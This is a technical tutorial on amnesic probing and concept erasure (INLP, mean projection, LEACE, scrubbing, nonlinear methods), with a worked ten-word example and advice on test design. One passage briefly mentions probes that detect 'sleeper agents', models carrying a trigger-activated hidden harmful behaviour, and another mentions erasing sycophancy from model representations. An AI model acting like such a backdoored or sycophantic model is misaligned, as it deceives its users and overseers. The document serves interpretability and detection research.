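# Judging whether a model uses a concept from what changes when the concept is erased

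## What erasing a concept is meant to show

Amnesic probing tests whether a neural network relies on a concept, such as part of speech or gender, to produce its output. A researcher edits the numbers the network computes partway through so that they no longer carry the concept, lets the rest of the network run, and compares the new output with the original. If the output changes, researchers usually conclude that the network was using the concept. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. A network's millions or billions of weights are set by training rather than by hand, so people mostly learn what it uses by experimenting on it.

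In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT, Google's 2018 language model, needs a word's part of speech to predict the word. BERT processes a sentence in twelve stages, or layers. Each layer computes a vector of 768 numbers for every word, called the word's representation at that layer. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The researchers took the vector for a word such as "ran", removed whatever let a simple classifier tell that it was a verb, and passed the edited vector to the unchanged final step. BERT's accuracy at predicting the word, which was visible in the input, fell from 94% to 62%.

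In such an experiment, H is the representation. Z is the concept label, the concept's recorded value for each example, here the part-of-speech tag. C is a correlated feature, something else in the representation that tends to vary with the concept. S is the output score, a number measuring the behavior under study, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of two candidate answers.

### Present is not the same as used

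The older way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts Z from H. A linear probe guesses the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in H. For BERT, such a probe predicts part of speech correctly 92% of the time, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. Many papers in the late 2010s reported results of this kind. These results show that the tag can be predicted from the vector, but it was easy to conclude from them that the model uses the tag.

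Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, identified the separate training of the probe and the model as the weak step. The model first learned its own task. The probe then learned to predict the label from the model's finished vectors, without using the model's output. A good probe score is therefore calculated from H and Z, without S.

Two experiments described in Belinkov's review show that a probe's success can be weak evidence that a model uses a property. Hewitt and Liang gave every word type a random label and trained probes to predict those labels. Some probes scored well because they could memorize each word's label. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still predict it from the models' vectors.

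The clearest recent case is *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026), which uses a task whose solution is fully known. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. The same structure can also be described by how deep the nesting is and how far apart two brackets sit in the tree of nested pairs. The researchers could recover all three quantities from the trained models, and they then interfered with each. Deleting the directions in H that encode depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and deleting a few distance directions barely reduced it. Blocking the model's attention to the correct opening bracket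 cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one point. Further interventions showed that depth and distance do help determine where the attention goes, so even here it would be too strong to call them "unused".

Larger models show similar gaps between what can be read from their activations and what affects their output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma that indicates whether a past gain or loss has been settled or exists only on paper, but pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the risks the model chose to take. The size of the gap also depends on the model. In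 *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the directions that encode a word's broader category had a fair amount of influence on the predictions of two Llama models but often had little in Qwen3 14B, although a linear readout could recover the category there too.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain areas. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that information in one area, even in a readable format, plays no role in producing behavior if no other part of the system receives it.

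Probes are still useful when it only matters whether a property is present in the representation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a probe for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behavior that a trigger switches on. The probe separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and it works equally well as an alarm whether or not the model uses the signal the probe detects. But the survey rules out inferring from a probe's accuracy that the model uses the property. Testing that requires changing the representation and seeing what happens.

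### The inference, premise by premise

Elazar and colleagues put the idea behind erasure as a conditional: if a model uses a property for a task, then removing the property should hurt the model's performance on that task. The conclusion people want runs the other way, from the damage to the use, and damage can have other causes. Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The label captures the concept.
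2. The edit removes the concept from the representation.
3. The edit removes nothing else that the model uses.
4. The rest of the model treats the edited vector as it would treat a vector that simply lacked the concept.
5. The model's behavior changed.

Therefore the model relied on the concept. In the experiment, a researcher directly observes only the fifth line. The other four are assumptions, and the researcher can check some of them better than others.

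The labels for the BERT test came from collections of annotated sentences. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, used a tagging program to label unannotated web text. Either way, someone has to choose the categories. Elazar and colleagues ran their test with 12 coarse tags and again with 45 fine ones, and BERT may have learned categories that match neither set. They also doubt that a network necessarily has a separate, abstract representation of part of speech.

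The word "removes" in the second premise is always relative to some class of probes. Most erasure methods aim for linear guardedness, meaning that no linear probe predicts the concept better than a constant guess. A network's later layers are nonlinear, so they may still recover the concept from a form that linear probes cannot detect. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they erased a property from one layer of BERT and probes on later layers could often predict it again. If the other premises hold, incomplete erasure will tend to make the concept look less important than it is, so this premise matters most when behavior hardly changes.

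A failure of the third premise matters more when erasing the concept has caused a big drop. A word's position in the sentence is correlated with its part of speech, so an edit that deletes everything predictive of part of speech also deletes some information about position. If the model needed position, its output will get worse even if it never used part of speech. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a trade-off between completeness, how fully an edit changes its target, and selectivity, how little it changes anything else. A stronger edit may remove more of the concept, but it may also remove more unrelated information. The paper adds that when erasing property A and erasing property B change the output equally, the experiment can't show which of the two the model was using.

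The fourth premise is easy to overlook. Training fitted the later layers to the vectors that the earlier layers normally produce, and an edited vector may be unlike any of those. The output can then get worse because the vector is unusual, even though it still contains everything needed for the right answer. Belrose and colleagues concede that almost any intervention on a network degrades its performance somewhat. The example with ten words below has this fault, and the damage can be calculated by hand.

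### Slope, residual and the rest, in ten words

Econometrics is useful for the third premise. Economists often cannot run a clean experiment, so they have had to work out what goes wrong when they attribute to one variable the effect of another that is correlated with it. They use only a few terms to describe this.

A linear regression predicts one variable from another using the straight line that minimizes the average squared error. The slope is the change in the prediction for each one-unit increase in the predictor, and it equals the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the predictor. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) fits Francis Galton's nineteenth-century measurements of families and gets a slope of 0.64, so the predicted height of a child is 0.64 inches greater where the parents' average height is an inch greater. Ding distinguishes this kind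 of association from what would happen to one variable if someone intervened on the other, and warns that most statistical tools are built for association. A probe also measures association, so it doesn't show what an intervention would change.

Consider ten words, five nouns (Z = +1) and five verbs (Z = −1). Let C be +1 if a word ends in -ion, -ness or -ment, and −1 otherwise. Many English nouns have these endings, as do a few verbs, such as "mention". Suppose a model computes its score from the ending alone, as S = 2C.

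| Words | Z | C | C predicted from Z | Residual | S before erasure | S after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision, kindness, movement, station | +1 | +1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| dog | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | −1.6 | −2 | −3.2 |
| mention (verb) | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.2 |
| eat, write, decide, bring | −1 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −2 | −0.8 |

Z and C each have mean 0 and variance 1. They agree in sign for eight words and disagree for two, so their covariance is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Because both variances are 1, the slope of C on Z and the correlation are also 0.6. The regression predicts an ending of 0.6 for every noun and −0.6 for every verb.

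A residual is the actual value minus the predicted one. "Decision" has a residual of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and "dog", a noun without the typical ending, has −1.6. The average squared residual over the ten words is 0.64. Since C has a variance of 1, part of speech accounts for the remaining 0.36. This share of variance explained is called R², and with a single predictor it equals the correlation squared.

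Holding a variable fixed means comparing only cases that have the same value of it. Among the five words with a noun-like ending, the four nouns and "mention" all score 2. Among the other five, "dog" and the four verbs all score −2. Part of speech therefore makes no difference when the ending is held fixed. Across all ten words, however, the five nouns average 1.2 and the five verbs −1.2, and a regression of S on Z alone has a slope of 1.2, which could be misread as the model favoring nouns. A regression that includes both variables makes the same comparison as holding the ending fixed, and gives a slope of 2 for the ending and 0 for part of speech.

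Another way to hold a variable fixed is to subtract whatever it predicts from the other variables and work with the residuals. The residuals in the table average zero for both nouns and verbs, so a linear probe given only those numbers can't do better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove more generally that linear probes can't beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean vector. An edit with access to each example's true label can always make the class means equal by replacing H with its residual from a regression on the label, because those residuals average zero within every class. Erasing a concept from a representation therefore looks very much like controlling for it.

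Amnesic probing differs from controlling for a variable in what happens after the subtraction. An economist refits the remaining slopes on the adjusted data, whereas amnesic probing runs the adjusted data through weights that were already trained on unadjusted data.

### Four things "relies on" can mean

Suppose the model in the table stores only two numbers for each word, Z and C, and chooses between answers A and B. Its readout (the part of the model between the representation and the output) computes S = 2C, where S is the log-probability of A minus the log-probability of B. A is the right answer for words with one of the listed endings, and B is the right answer for all others. Whether this model relies on part of speech depends on what we mean by that.

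| Sense of "relies on" | The test | This model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Change the concept in the input. Does the output change? | Yes |
| Internal variable | Change the model's own stored value of the concept and nothing else. Does the output change? | No |
| Frozen readout | Erase the concept from H and leave the readout as it was. Does the model do worse? | Yes |
| Refitted readout | Erase the concept from H and retrain the readout. Does it do worse? | No |

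The input test gives a yes because turning a noun into a verb usually changes its ending. Swap "decision" for "decide" and the score goes from 2 to −2. ("Dog" and "mention" are exceptions, since English uses each of them as both noun and verb without changing a letter.)

The internal-variable test gives a negative result because the readout ignores the first stored number. Flipping that number from +1 to −1 while leaving the second alone does not change S. Philosophers have a stricter version of this sense. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that an internal variable R represents a property P only if R carries information about P, the system uses that information, and R can misrepresent P. The last criterion helps distinguish the first two senses in the table. If a model has stored "noun" for a word that is really a verb, and its output matches the stored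 label, then the output depends on the stored variable and not on the grammar of the sentence.

Erasure sets the first number to zero, because Z predicts itself perfectly, and replaces the second with the residual from the table. Deleting the first number alone would not remove the concept, because a probe that saw only the ending could still guess the part of speech of eight words out of ten. The frozen readout then doubles the residual. The score for "decision" drops from 2 to 0.8, which lowers the model's confidence in the right answer from 88% to 69%. The average log loss, a standard penalty for putting low probability on the right answer, rises from 0.13 to 0.30. Accuracy stays the same because all ten scores keep their sign, so a researcher who recorded only accuracy would have reported no effect.

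Retraining the readout to multiply the residual by 5 instead of 2 restores the original score of 2 for "decision" and makes the model even more confident about "dog" and "mention". The edited vector still contained the information needed for the right answers, but the old weights were too small for it, so the fourth premise had failed. This conclusion depends on how performance is measured. If the task were to reproduce the original scores of 2 and −2 as closely as possible, a retrained linear readout would still have an average squared error of 1.44, and the last answer in the table would change to yes.

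The three most important papers on this method define "use" differently. Elazar and colleagues measure frozen-readout reliance. They count a property as used when removing it hurts the existing model more than a comparable random edit would, and they retrain only as a side check. Readers could easily take their conclusions, such as that part of speech is important for word prediction, as claims about an internal variable, which the measurement does not establish by itself. Elazar and colleagues do caution readers about causal interpretations.

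Belrose and colleagues say that "use" is often vague and depends on the application. They commit only to a necessary condition, that the model's output must share information with the concept. This condition is weak, because the ten-word model meets it (its score has a correlation of 0.6 with part of speech) while completely ignoring its own part-of-speech number. For language models, they measure frozen-readout reliance as the increase in loss after erasing part of speech at every layer.

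In a different experiment, the researchers report results for both a frozen and a refitted readout. They erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict people's professions. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3% with the frozen classifier but recovered to 78.1% when they refitted it, so about two-fifths of an already small loss came from the mismatch between old weights and new vectors. They also measured bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized a person's true profession. That gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 with the frozen classifier, but only to 0.158 with the refitted one. A reader would therefore draw rather different conclusions about how much gender mattered depending on which classifier's results they used.

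Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, define reliance on a concept through changes to the input. In their terms, a feature derives from a concept if changing the concept, and the text along with it, changes the feature, and a classifier relies on the concept if it uses such features. They could test this directly on artificial sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length. They altered the length and recorded how far the predicted probability moved. No one knows how to rewrite a real tweet so that only the author's gender or race is different, so for tweets they used an indirect score. They took the examples in which the usual pairing of concept and correct answer does not hold, and compared the classifier's accuracy on them with that of a second classifier trained not to use the concept.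 The difficulty of rewriting text is also a large part of erasure's appeal, because erasure needs labels but no rewritten sentences.

The drawback of erasure is that an experimenter who sees only the scores cannot tell a feature that the concept brings about from one that merely tends to accompany it. Suppose C in the ten-word example stood for position in the sentence, early or late, with the same values as before. Swapping a noun for a verb in the same slot would no longer change C, so by the input test the model would not use C. Yet every number in the table would stay the same, including the scores after erasure. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers to ignore a concept and found that they still lost accuracy when it was erased. Amnesic probing would conclude that the classifiers used the concept. Kumar and colleagues call that conclusion false, and by the input standard it is. By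 the frozen-readout standard the drop was real, and the mistake is to describe it as reliance on the concept.

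## Choosing a way to erase the concept

Different methods of erasing a concept from a representation can give different results for the same model. The ten-word model stores Z as a label number and C as an ending number, and computes S = 2C. It gives "decision" a score of 2 before part of speech is erased and 0, 0.59 or 0.8 afterwards, depending on which of three common methods is used. A trained linear probe does no better than a constant guess after any of them, so we can't use the probe to choose among them.

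| Words | Before | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision, kindness, movement, station | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.18, 0.29) | (0, 0.4) |
| dog | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −1.18) | (0, −1.6) |
| mention (verb) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, 1.18) | (0, 1.6) |
| eat, write, decide, bring | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.18, −0.29) | (0, −0.4) |
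| Average squared change | | 1 | 2 | 1.53 | 1.36 |

All three methods delete directions. A direction w is a list of weights, one for each number in the vector h, and h·w is the weighted sum. The simplest way to delete w is to replace h with

h − (h·w / w·w) w

This makes the weighted sum zero for every example and leaves alone whatever lies at right angles to w.

### Probing again and again

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, the method behind the original BERT experiment. It works as follows:

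1. Train a linear probe to predict Z from H, and take its weights as w.
2. Delete w from every vector.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and repeat, until no new probe beats guessing the most common label.

One round is rarely enough, because other directions also partly predict the concept. In the ten-word example, a least-squares probe puts all its weight on the label number. After INLP deletes that number, the next probe uses the ending, and deleting the ending leaves (0, 0) for every word. INLP has erased part of speech by erasing everything, including the only number the readout uses.

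Real vectors take many more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, an older set of vectors with one fixed vector per word. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that INLP took 779 projections to erase 41 types of grammatical relation from BERT. Each BERT vector has only 768 numbers, so some of those projections must have removed directions that were already deleted.

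Even then, INLP may not remove the concept completely. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that after 32 rounds of INLP to erase a signal of correctness from five language models, probes still had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.75. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Deleting a single direction with a different method, RLACE, lowered the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.51. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced RLACE, which optimizes a projection of fixed size against a probe trained to recover the concept.

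### Making the class averages equal

Mean projection finds its direction without training a probe. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) takes w to be the difference between the two class means. In the table, nouns average (1, 0.6) and verbs (−1, −0.6), so w = (2, 1.2), and deleting w moves both averages to (0, 0). With k classes, the method deletes k − 1 directions. For gender in GloVe, one projection did what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues attribute this to INLP's usual probe, a support vector machine, which sets its direction mostly from the examples near the edges of the two classes.

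Equal averages are enough because of the equivalence mentioned earlier. In its full form, which Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE*, it covers three statements:

- No linear probe has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- Every class has the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of H has zero covariance with the label.

The first statement is the exact definition of linear guardedness. A loss is convex if spreading predictions out without changing their average never lowers the average penalty. Log loss and squared error are convex.

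If nouns and verbs have the same average vector, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess at telling them apart under a convex loss. A linear probe's average output over all nouns is its output for the average noun vector, and likewise for verbs, so its average output is the same for both. By convexity, the probe's average loss on each class is at least the loss at that average output. Always guessing that output would therefore do at least as well as the probe.

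Conversely, suppose some coordinate has a different average for nouns than for verbs. Its covariance with the label is then nonzero, because a coordinate's covariance with membership of a class equals the share of examples in the class times the gap between the class mean and the overall mean. If we start from the best constant guess and give that coordinate a tiny weight, the log loss changes at a rate proportional to this covariance. A small weight of the right sign therefore gives a lower loss than any constant guess.

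The condition about convex losses matters because a rule can still classify most of the words correctly after LEACE. The ending number is then positive for "decision", its three companions and "mention", and negative for the other five words. A rule that labels every word with a positive number a noun would get eight of the ten right. A probe trained with log loss, which is convex, never learns that rule, because "dog" and "mention" lie so far on the wrong side that they cancel the gains on the other eight. Ravfogel and colleagues defined guarding by accuracy, so by their definition this erasure failed. Haghighatkhah and colleagues similarly warn that a few outliers can drag a class mean away from most of its examples.

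Linear guardedness also applies to a dataset as a whole and may not hold within parts of it. Among the five words with a noun-like ending, LEACE leaves the nouns at 0.4 and the verb at 1.6, so a probe trained on those five can predict the label perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this is unavoidable for two correlated yes-or-no labels. If an edit equalizes the class means for one label and the vectors still carry a linear signal of the other, the first label's class means must differ within at least one group defined by the second.

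### LEACE, the smallest affine edit

An affine edit multiplies the vector by a matrix P and adds a constant. Let σ be the list of covariances between each coordinate of H and the label. Belrose and colleagues show that the edit achieves linear guardedness exactly when Pσ = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE is the solution with the smallest average squared change. It needs the mean μ of the representation and its covariance matrix Σ, and it has three steps:

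1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by W = Σ^(−1/2), which gives every direction a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between coordinates.
2. **Project.** Find the part of the whitened vector that lies along Wσ, the direction that covaries with the label.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply that part by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates, and subtract it from h.

As a formula, with Q for the projection onto Wσ:

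r(h) = h − W⁻¹QW(h − μ)

In the ten-word example, μ is zero, Σ has 1s on the diagonal and 0.6s off it, and σ = (1, 0.6). Whitening turns "decision" from (1, 1) into (0.79, 0.79) and σ into (0.95, 0.32). The part of the whitened word that lies along whitened σ happens to be (0.95, 0.32) too. Unwhitening that part gives (1, 0.6), and subtracting this from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0.4).

When the label is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula simplifies to r(h) = h − σẑ/R², where ẑ is the label that a linear regression predicts from h, and R² is the share of the label's variance that the regression explains. LEACE therefore estimates the label from the vector and subtracts a multiple of σ proportional to that estimate.

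Mean projection and LEACE both move every word along the direction (1, 0.6), but by different amounts. Mean projection moves "decision" by 1.18 times that vector and "dog" by 0.29 times, because it deletes everything along the direction, including variation due to the ending. LEACE moves every noun by exactly that vector and every verb by the same amount in the opposite direction. LEACE is an oblique projection because it moves the words onto a line that isn't at right angles to the direction of movement.

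LEACE changes the vectors by 1.36 on average, compared with 1.53 for mean projection. Mean projection is orthogonal, so it moves each point to the nearest place on a given line, but a different line can allow a smaller average change. The condition Pσ = 0 requires only that the direction σ be removed, so LEACE can choose where the vectors land to keep the average change small.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got similar results from the two methods on BERT. They recommend starting with mean projection, which takes less computation, and adding LEACE if the checks raise doubts. They describe mean projection as heuristic, but by the equivalence above it also guarantees linear guardedness, as long as it removes the whole subspace spanned by the differences between class means. LEACE still seems the better default for amnesic probing because it makes a smaller edit, which is less likely to damage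 something else. Even LEACE has to change the ending number, though.

### The number of deleted directions

Ravfogel and colleagues wrote that "dozens to hundreds" of directions span the gender information in GloVe. Such a count does not measure the size of the concept inside the model, as Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*.

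The ten words show the problem. Suppose the model stored Z and C − 0.6Z instead of Z and C. The information would be the same, because adding 0.6Z to the second number recovers C, and a readout with adjusted weights would produce the same scores. But INLP would stop after one round instead of two, because C − 0.6Z has no covariance with the label.

The theorem uses a normally distributed quantity G, whose sign is the label, and independent noise N. The representation is (G + aN, N), where a sets how much noise is added to the first coordinate. Changing a is an invertible change of coordinates. An INLP-style procedure with a least-squares probe deletes one direction when a = 0 and two otherwise, although deleting one well-chosen direction is always enough.

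This happens because the best probe's direction differs from the direction that separates the class means. The probe has weights (1, −a), which subtract the noise to recover G, while the class means differ along (1, 0). Deleting the probe's direction removes the whole difference between the means only if the two directions coincide. Jin and colleagues also prove a version for probes with r outputs, in which the number of deleted directions goes from r to 2r. In a simulation with eight dimensions and a concept that needs two, the procedure deleted all eight in each of 50 skewed coordinate systems, at each of four degrees of skew.

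The number of deleted directions depends on both the erasure procedure and the coordinates, so researchers should report it along with the probe, its regularization and the stopping rule. LEACE avoids the dependence on coordinates by adjusting for the covariances among them, so equivalent representations get equivalent edits. For a concept with k classes, it also deletes at most k − 1 directions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360.

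### Erasing with the true label

LEACE has to estimate the label from the vector. If a researcher has the true label of every example, oracle erasure can use it directly:

h′ = h − σ(Z − mean of Z) / variance of Z

For two classes of equal size, this moves each class halfway towards the other. In the ten-word example, the result is the same as LEACE's because the label number is the true label.

The two methods give different results when the vector predicts the label imperfectly. If the model stored only the ending, LEACE would have to set that single number to zero for every word, because no other affine edit removes its covariance with the label. Oracle erasure would leave the residuals calculated earlier: 0.4 for "decision", −1.6 for "dog", 1.6 for "mention" and −0.4 for "eat". Its average squared change would be 0.36, compared with 1 for LEACE, so it would preserve much more of the ending.

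But those four values are all different, so a learner that can memorize which value goes with which class now gets all ten words right, up from eight. EleutherAI, which developed LEACE, warns about this effect. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on oracle-erased data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Because the edit depends on the label, it can add information about the label to the vector in a form that linear probes don't detect.

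EleutherAI suggests oracle erasure mainly for frozen models, which cannot adapt to these traces. LEACE is safer for a test that retrains a nonlinear readout, because it computes the edited vector from the original vector alone and so can't add information about the label. Another EleutherAI variant finds the smallest edit among all functions of the vector, including nonlinear ones. It doesn't need the label at run time, but it does need a good estimate of the label's expected value for every possible vector, which is hard to get in high dimensions.

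### Erasing at every layer

If a concept is erased at only one layer, later layers can compute it again. Concept scrubbing therefore erases the concept at every layer in sequence. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE on the first layer's vectors, apply it, and pass the edited vectors to the next layer. They then fit a new eraser on that layer's output and continue to the end of the network.

Running the clean model once, fitting an eraser for each layer, and switching them all on together would be simpler, but it can fail because every edit changes the vectors that later layers produce. Suppose the ten-word model had another layer that copies the label number and replaces the ending number with its sign, +1 or −1. This layer leaves clean vectors unchanged, so the eraser fitted there is the same as before. It sets the label number to 0 and subtracts 0.6 times that number from the ending number.

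With both erasers on, "decision" leaves the first one as (0, 0.4), and the new layer turns it into (0, 1). The second eraser then subtracts 0.6 times zero, so the ending number stays at its full strength of 1, and nouns and verbs again have different averages. An eraser fitted on the vectors that arrive when the first eraser is on would remove this difference by setting the ending number to 0.

The example also shows a drawback of scrubbing. After scrubbing, every word scores 0, even though the readout never used the label number. Scrubbing each additional layer may delete more features that are merely correlated with the concept.

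Scrubbing with an oblique projection can also sometimes lengthen vectors. LEACE, for example, increases the length of the "dog" vector from 1.41 to 1.6. In Belrose and colleagues' early experiments, vectors at certain layers of some models grew so much that the outputs were no longer valid numbers. They prevent this by blending in just enough of an orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. The blend still achieves linear guardedness.

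Researchers have since used scrubbing for other concepts. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses it to remove syntactic knowledge from models trained for translation and for semantic parsing (turning sentences into logical forms).

### Nonlinear erasure

Linear methods equalize the class averages but leave other differences between classes in place. Nonlinear methods try to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for every class. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) does this with a reversible transformation for each class, which alternately rotates the vectors and reshapes each coordinate until the class forms a standard bell-shaped cloud. A classifier predicts the class of each new vector to determine which transformation to apply. If everything works, nouns and verbs end up in the same cloud and no probe can separate them.

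The theory behind MUtE rests on several assumptions:

- The vectors of each class spread continuously over the whole space, with no empty regions. Text produces isolated points, so Saillenfest assumes some smoothing.
- The classifier is almost never wrong. A misclassified vector goes through the wrong transformation.
- Changing the concept mostly shifts a vector by a fixed amount. Many possible transformations would make the classes match, and this assumption helps to choose among them.
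- There is only one concept to erase, and it has a limited set of values.

In Saillenfest's tests on four text datasets, MUtE reduced the accuracy of nonlinear probes to about that of guessing the most common class. On the biographies, a classifier retrained on the edited vectors predicted professions with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 80.0% on the originals. With two earlier nonlinear methods, accuracy fell to 55.4% and 51.2%. On a dataset of tweets, however, MUtE reduced accuracy slightly more than either of them. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) examines this trade-off in more detail by recording how the usefulness of the vectors changes as erasure gets stronger.

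MUtE is hard to use for amnesic probing with a frozen readout. It maps vectors into a new space, where they form bell-shaped distributions. The later layers weren't trained on vectors like these, so a large drop in performance would be weak evidence that the model uses the concept. The transformations are reversible, so running an edited noun vector backwards through the verb transformation gives a verb-like vector in the original coordinates. The frozen layers can process that vector, but this swaps the concept instead of erasing it.

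In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) introduce a newer method that trains one network to compress the vector into a form independent of the concept, and another to rebuild the original vector from that form and the concept's label. They prove that a perfect version removes the concept and keeps everything else, provided that everything else is independent of the concept. This assumption matters even more here, because it fails in exactly the cases where an erasure test is hardest to interpret, such as the running example, though their simulations suggest that small violations do only a little harm.

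Belrose and colleagues doubt that a general solution exists. A network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form, and no practical method could then find it or remove it cleanly. For most tests of a frozen model, it makes sense to start with a linear eraser and state that the erasure is linear.

### What to decide before running the test

Each choice below can change the result, so a researcher should write them down before looking at the model's behavior.

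A researcher who tries erasing the concept at each of BERT's twelve layers and reports only the largest effect has had twelve chances to find one. The layer with the largest effect can also depend on the erasure method. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, the effect was largest at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. If there is no reason to favor one layer, the researcher can report the results for all of them or use scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer.

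**Token position.** Models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a vector for each. For part of speech, Belrose and colleagues gave every piece of a word the whole word's tag. For the biographies, they used one vector for the entire text. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, fitted LEACE on the average of all the token vectors. An eraser fitted on such averages isn't guaranteed to remove the concept from individual token vectors, so it has to be fitted on the same kind of vector that the test will edit.

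**Label source.** The researcher should state who or what assigns the labels and fix the number of categories, which limits the size of the edit. LEACE deletes at most 11 directions with 12 part-of-speech tags, and at most 44 with 45 tags. It also helps to say what the erased state means. *LIBERTy* applies LEACE only where a label of 0 means that the concept is absent, but the formula doesn't require this. LEACE gives all classes the same average, which for nouns and verbs is a point between the two, not a word without a part of speech.

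A full description of the eraser covers the method and its settings. For INLP, these settings include the type of probe, the stopping rule and the maximum number of rounds. For oracle erasure, the researcher should also say whether they retrained anything on the edited vectors.

**The eraser should be fitted and tested on separate data.** Linear guardedness is guaranteed only on the examples used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues point out that a trained linear probe must fail on those examples by construction, so its failure there is no evidence about new ones. On new data, some difference between the class means remains, and its squared size grows roughly with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples.

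Much of the information about a concept can remain after erasure. Jin and colleagues simulated vectors of 1,024 numbers in which a single known coordinate determined the concept. After mean projection fitted on 100 examples, a fresh probe still reached an AUC of 0.88 on new data. With 8,000 examples it reached 0.57, and deleting the true coordinate brought it to 0.50. A probe may therefore succeed after erasure only because the eraser was fitted on too little data.

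In a sound design, the researcher fits the eraser on one set of examples, trains a new probe on a second set after applying the eraser to it, and measures both the probe and the model's behavior on a third. Related examples should stay in the same set. For example, He and colleagues kept all X-rays of the same patient in one set, and the equivalent for text is to avoid splitting a document across sets.

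The fitting data must also cover the kinds of cases that appear in the test. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (2026) describes using LEACE to remove information about which language a sentence is in. A linear classifier's accuracy fell clearly for the languages in the fitting data but stayed at almost 100% for six others, including German, Turkish and Swahili.

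## Running the test and its two standard comparisons

After the researcher chooses a concept, a layer and an eraser, amnesic probing has seven steps. Elazar and colleagues introduced most of them in 2020, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the third step in 2025.

1. Train a probe on the original vectors and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. If the probe does no better, there is no linear signal to erase.
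2. Erase the concept from the vectors.
3. Train a new probe on the edited vectors and confirm that it does no better than a constant guess.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited vectors without changing any weights.
5. Measure the change in accuracy and the shift in the model's output distribution.
6. Make the random-direction comparison: delete as many random directions as the erasure deleted, and repeat steps 4 and 5.
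7. Make the restored-label comparison: add the concept label to the edited vectors, retrain the readout, and see whether performance returns.

Step 3 needs a new probe because the old one must fail once its direction is erased, even if other directions still predict the concept. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking the depth of nested brackets. After one direction was erased, new probes were within 0.02 of the accuracy measured before erasure in 58 of 60 runs. Yet on the bracket task, erasing that direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third. Behavior can therefore change a lot while the concept is still fully available.

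Even LEACE can fail this check on new examples. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, Razdan and Balamurugan (2026) used it to erase traits such as sycophancy and humor from the representations of Qwen and Llama models. New probes still classified 66.3% of held-out examples correctly, compared with 89.3% before erasure and 50% for guessing. Each eraser learned from only 120 examples. A behavioral test after such an erasure would measure the effect of removing only part of the concept.

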